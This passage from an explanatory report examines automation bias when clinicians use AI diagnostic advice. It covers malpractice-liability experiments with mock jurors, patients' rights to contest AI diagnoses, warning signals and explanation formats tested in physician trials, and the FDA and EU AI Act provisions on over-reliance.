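The same concern applies in court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a physician who had treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

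*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. It included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision.

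| AI advice | Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A physician who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual treatment, so the first two rows mix two possible reasons for blame. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the physician had overruled the AI to give it (5.77 compared with 4.55). The gap for the nonstandard dose was also 1.22 points. In the 2023 American sample, both gaps were 0.42 points. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose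 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but their gap for the standard dose was not statistically significant.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what seems usual. The smaller gaps in 2023 are only weak evidence against this prediction, because different companies recruited the two American samples and both teams excluded a third or more of their participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

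In every version of the story the patient was harmed, so the physicians who rejected the AI's advice had rejected good advice. When a physician rightly overrules bad advice, often no patient is injured and no one sues. Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of blame. Suppose following a suggestion carries a 10% chance of harm, and jurors would blame the physician in 40% of the cases where harm occurs. The risk of liability is then 4%. If contesting the suggestion cuts the chance of harm to 3%, the risk falls to 1.8%, even if jurors would then blame the physician 60% of the time.

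Radiologists face a similar penalty when AI finds something they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes Michael Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

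Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

A radiologist who expects to be blamed for disagreeing may follow up findings they think are false alarms. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers points out that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. These experiments used short written cases, without opposing lawyers or a jury that had to agree, so the percentages are poor predictions of real verdicts. But fear of liability can affect clinicians' decisions even if few cases reach court.

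### What a patient needs in order to contest

Patients can contest a diagnosis too. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients can use this right effectively only if they can get enough information, and they list 13 things a patient may need to know.

| What the patient may contest | Information needed |
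|---|---|
| Use of personal data | The types of data and their sources |
| Bias | The data the system learned from, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the system went through |
| Performance | The system's accuracy, how testers measured it, the main findings behind the diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would change the diagnosis |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what clinicians did, and who is legally responsible |

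Ploug and Holm do not expect doctors to go through all this with every patient, since most will be satisfied with an ordinary explanation. But they think a doctor who has used AI advice must always tell the patient. In a later talk, Holm (2024) added rights to a second opinion and to care without AI.

The most useful item for the invented patient would be the main findings behind the diagnosis, because the patient could say if the calf pain was missing. Patients also have an advantage over clinicians because they may see such an output only once or twice, too few times to get used to it. But some are too ill to check a list of findings, and others would hesitate to challenge a doctor and a computer together.

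One objection to more contesting is that it can lower accuracy when the software is better than the clinician. Suppose the software is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians replace its diagnosis for 100 of them. If they choose the 100 at random, they discard about 90 correct diagnoses and correct at most about 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 82% at best. Even if 60 of the 100 diagnoses were wrong and clinicians corrected 45 of them, accuracy would rise only to 90.5%, because they would also have discarded 40 correct diagnoses.

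The objection is realistic, since in the trial by Everett and colleagues the AI alone did about as well as physicians using it. Ploug and Holm argue that contestability need not reduce the AI system's own performance, because it doesn't require developers to use a simpler model. Their argument doesn't answer the objection, which is about the final diagnosis.

Clinicians can contest a suggestion without overriding it. A doctor who suspects a clot can order a test and keep the software's diagnosis until the result arrives. Some patients will then have an unnecessary test, which may be acceptable if the disease is dangerous and the test is safe. Clinicians also often know something the software doesn't, such as a recent flight the patient mentioned. For such a patient, the software's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy when that kind of information is missing. Accuracy can't settle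 some disputes, such as whether a hospital should have used a patient's data at all.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to encourage clinicians to contest suggestions indiscriminately. They need help to contest wrong suggestions more often without rejecting more of the correct ones.

### Warnings about particular answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tried to give physicians this kind of help. They randomised 72 physicians trained in AI use into two groups. Everyone diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light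 colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who received these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because 20 hours of training had not been enough to protect physicians from flawed advice in the team's earlier trial. But physicians received both signals together, so this trial can't show whether the benchmark figure helped.

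The signals may also work less well on mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers had inserted the errors into its recommendations, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models lack the same knowledge, they may all approve the same wrong answer, and the light will stay green. The light is also automated advice, so while some physicians may have checked the case more carefully when they saw red, others may simply have trusted the light more than ChatGPT.

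A much larger share of warnings would be false in a clinic than in the trial, because fewer recommendations would be wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. Then 89% of red lights are justified when half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but only 30% are justified when 5% are wrong. Over months, clinicians could learn to ignore the red light as they ignore other alerts. Six cases are far too few to show whether this happens.

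### Recording a judgement first

Another approach is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. Bach and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and found it less helpful, than those who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. They took no longer. Agreeing less often is an improvement only if the added disagreement is mainly with the AI's mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI was usually right, answering first brought no significant benefit.

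A recorded first judgement may also lower the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were presumably responding to the more careful process. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra reading from the effect of reading first without AI.

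Clinicians who record a first answer every day could stay in practice, or they could start typing a quick guess just to reach the AI's answer. Hospitals could check which is happening by tracking the accuracy of first answers over time, even while clinicians use the software on every case.

### Explanations that help or mislead

An explanation gives the clinician something specific to contest. If the software attributes breathlessness to heart failure because of "swelling in both ankles", a doctor who has seen only one swollen ankle can tell where the reasoning went wrong. But an explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

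In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any errors in the output.

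Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

The step-by-step format also gave the correct diagnosis more often, in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. In one case, a woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and cancer had spread through her body. The step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma of the eye, which was not on the list. Radiologists who did better with the step-by-step format may have benefited as much from its more accurate diagnoses as from its reasoning.

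When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage over the control group shrank to 4.6 points, and radiologists with the list did 4.8 points worse than the control group. These figures are hard to interpret because explanations may work partly by making people spend longer on a case. The study is fair evidence that the format of advice matters, but weaker evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Testing that directly would require giving clinicians the same diagnoses, right and wrong, with and without the reasoning.

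None of these experiments followed clinicians over months. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study saw 20 cases each, so the results can't show whether clinicians would still read the arguments, which averaged about 190 words, after seeing a thousand of them. Long-term users might learn to spot weak arguments, or might come to treat any explanation as a sign that the answer is sound.

### What US and EU rules ask for

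The FDA issued its final guidance on decision support in January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version dated 29 January, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The most relevant is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Developers can use other methods that also allow independent review. The guidance is not legally binding, but the criteria come from a statute.

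The FDA is concerned about automation bias in urgent decisions because clinicians have little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the criterion. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical".

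These recommendations address whether clinicians can review the basis for a suggestion, but not whether they still do so after a year. A doctor might read the description of the algorithm once, in the first week. A notice about missing data, such as "No information about leg pain", could help for longer because it changes with the patient, provided the doctor still reads it. The FDA's advice on independent review does not ask developers to measure whether clinicians' reliance changes with use.

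The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess them.

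This duty does not yet apply to them, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The duty could still change before then, since the European Commission has proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

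The word "remain" suggests lasting awareness, so the EU provision comes closer than the FDA's guidance to addressing repeated use. Awareness may do some good, since the lasting effect of the Practice Fusion prompt on opioid prescribing was smaller in states where more people had searched for the company's name. But a provider could try to meet the duty with a permanent on-screen warning, which clinicians may stop reading. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

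Neither provision requires anyone to check whether clinicians contest wrong suggestions less often after long use. A rule could require hospitals to test this each year by planting errors in simulated cases, so that no patient is at risk, and to report the results for new and long-term users separately.
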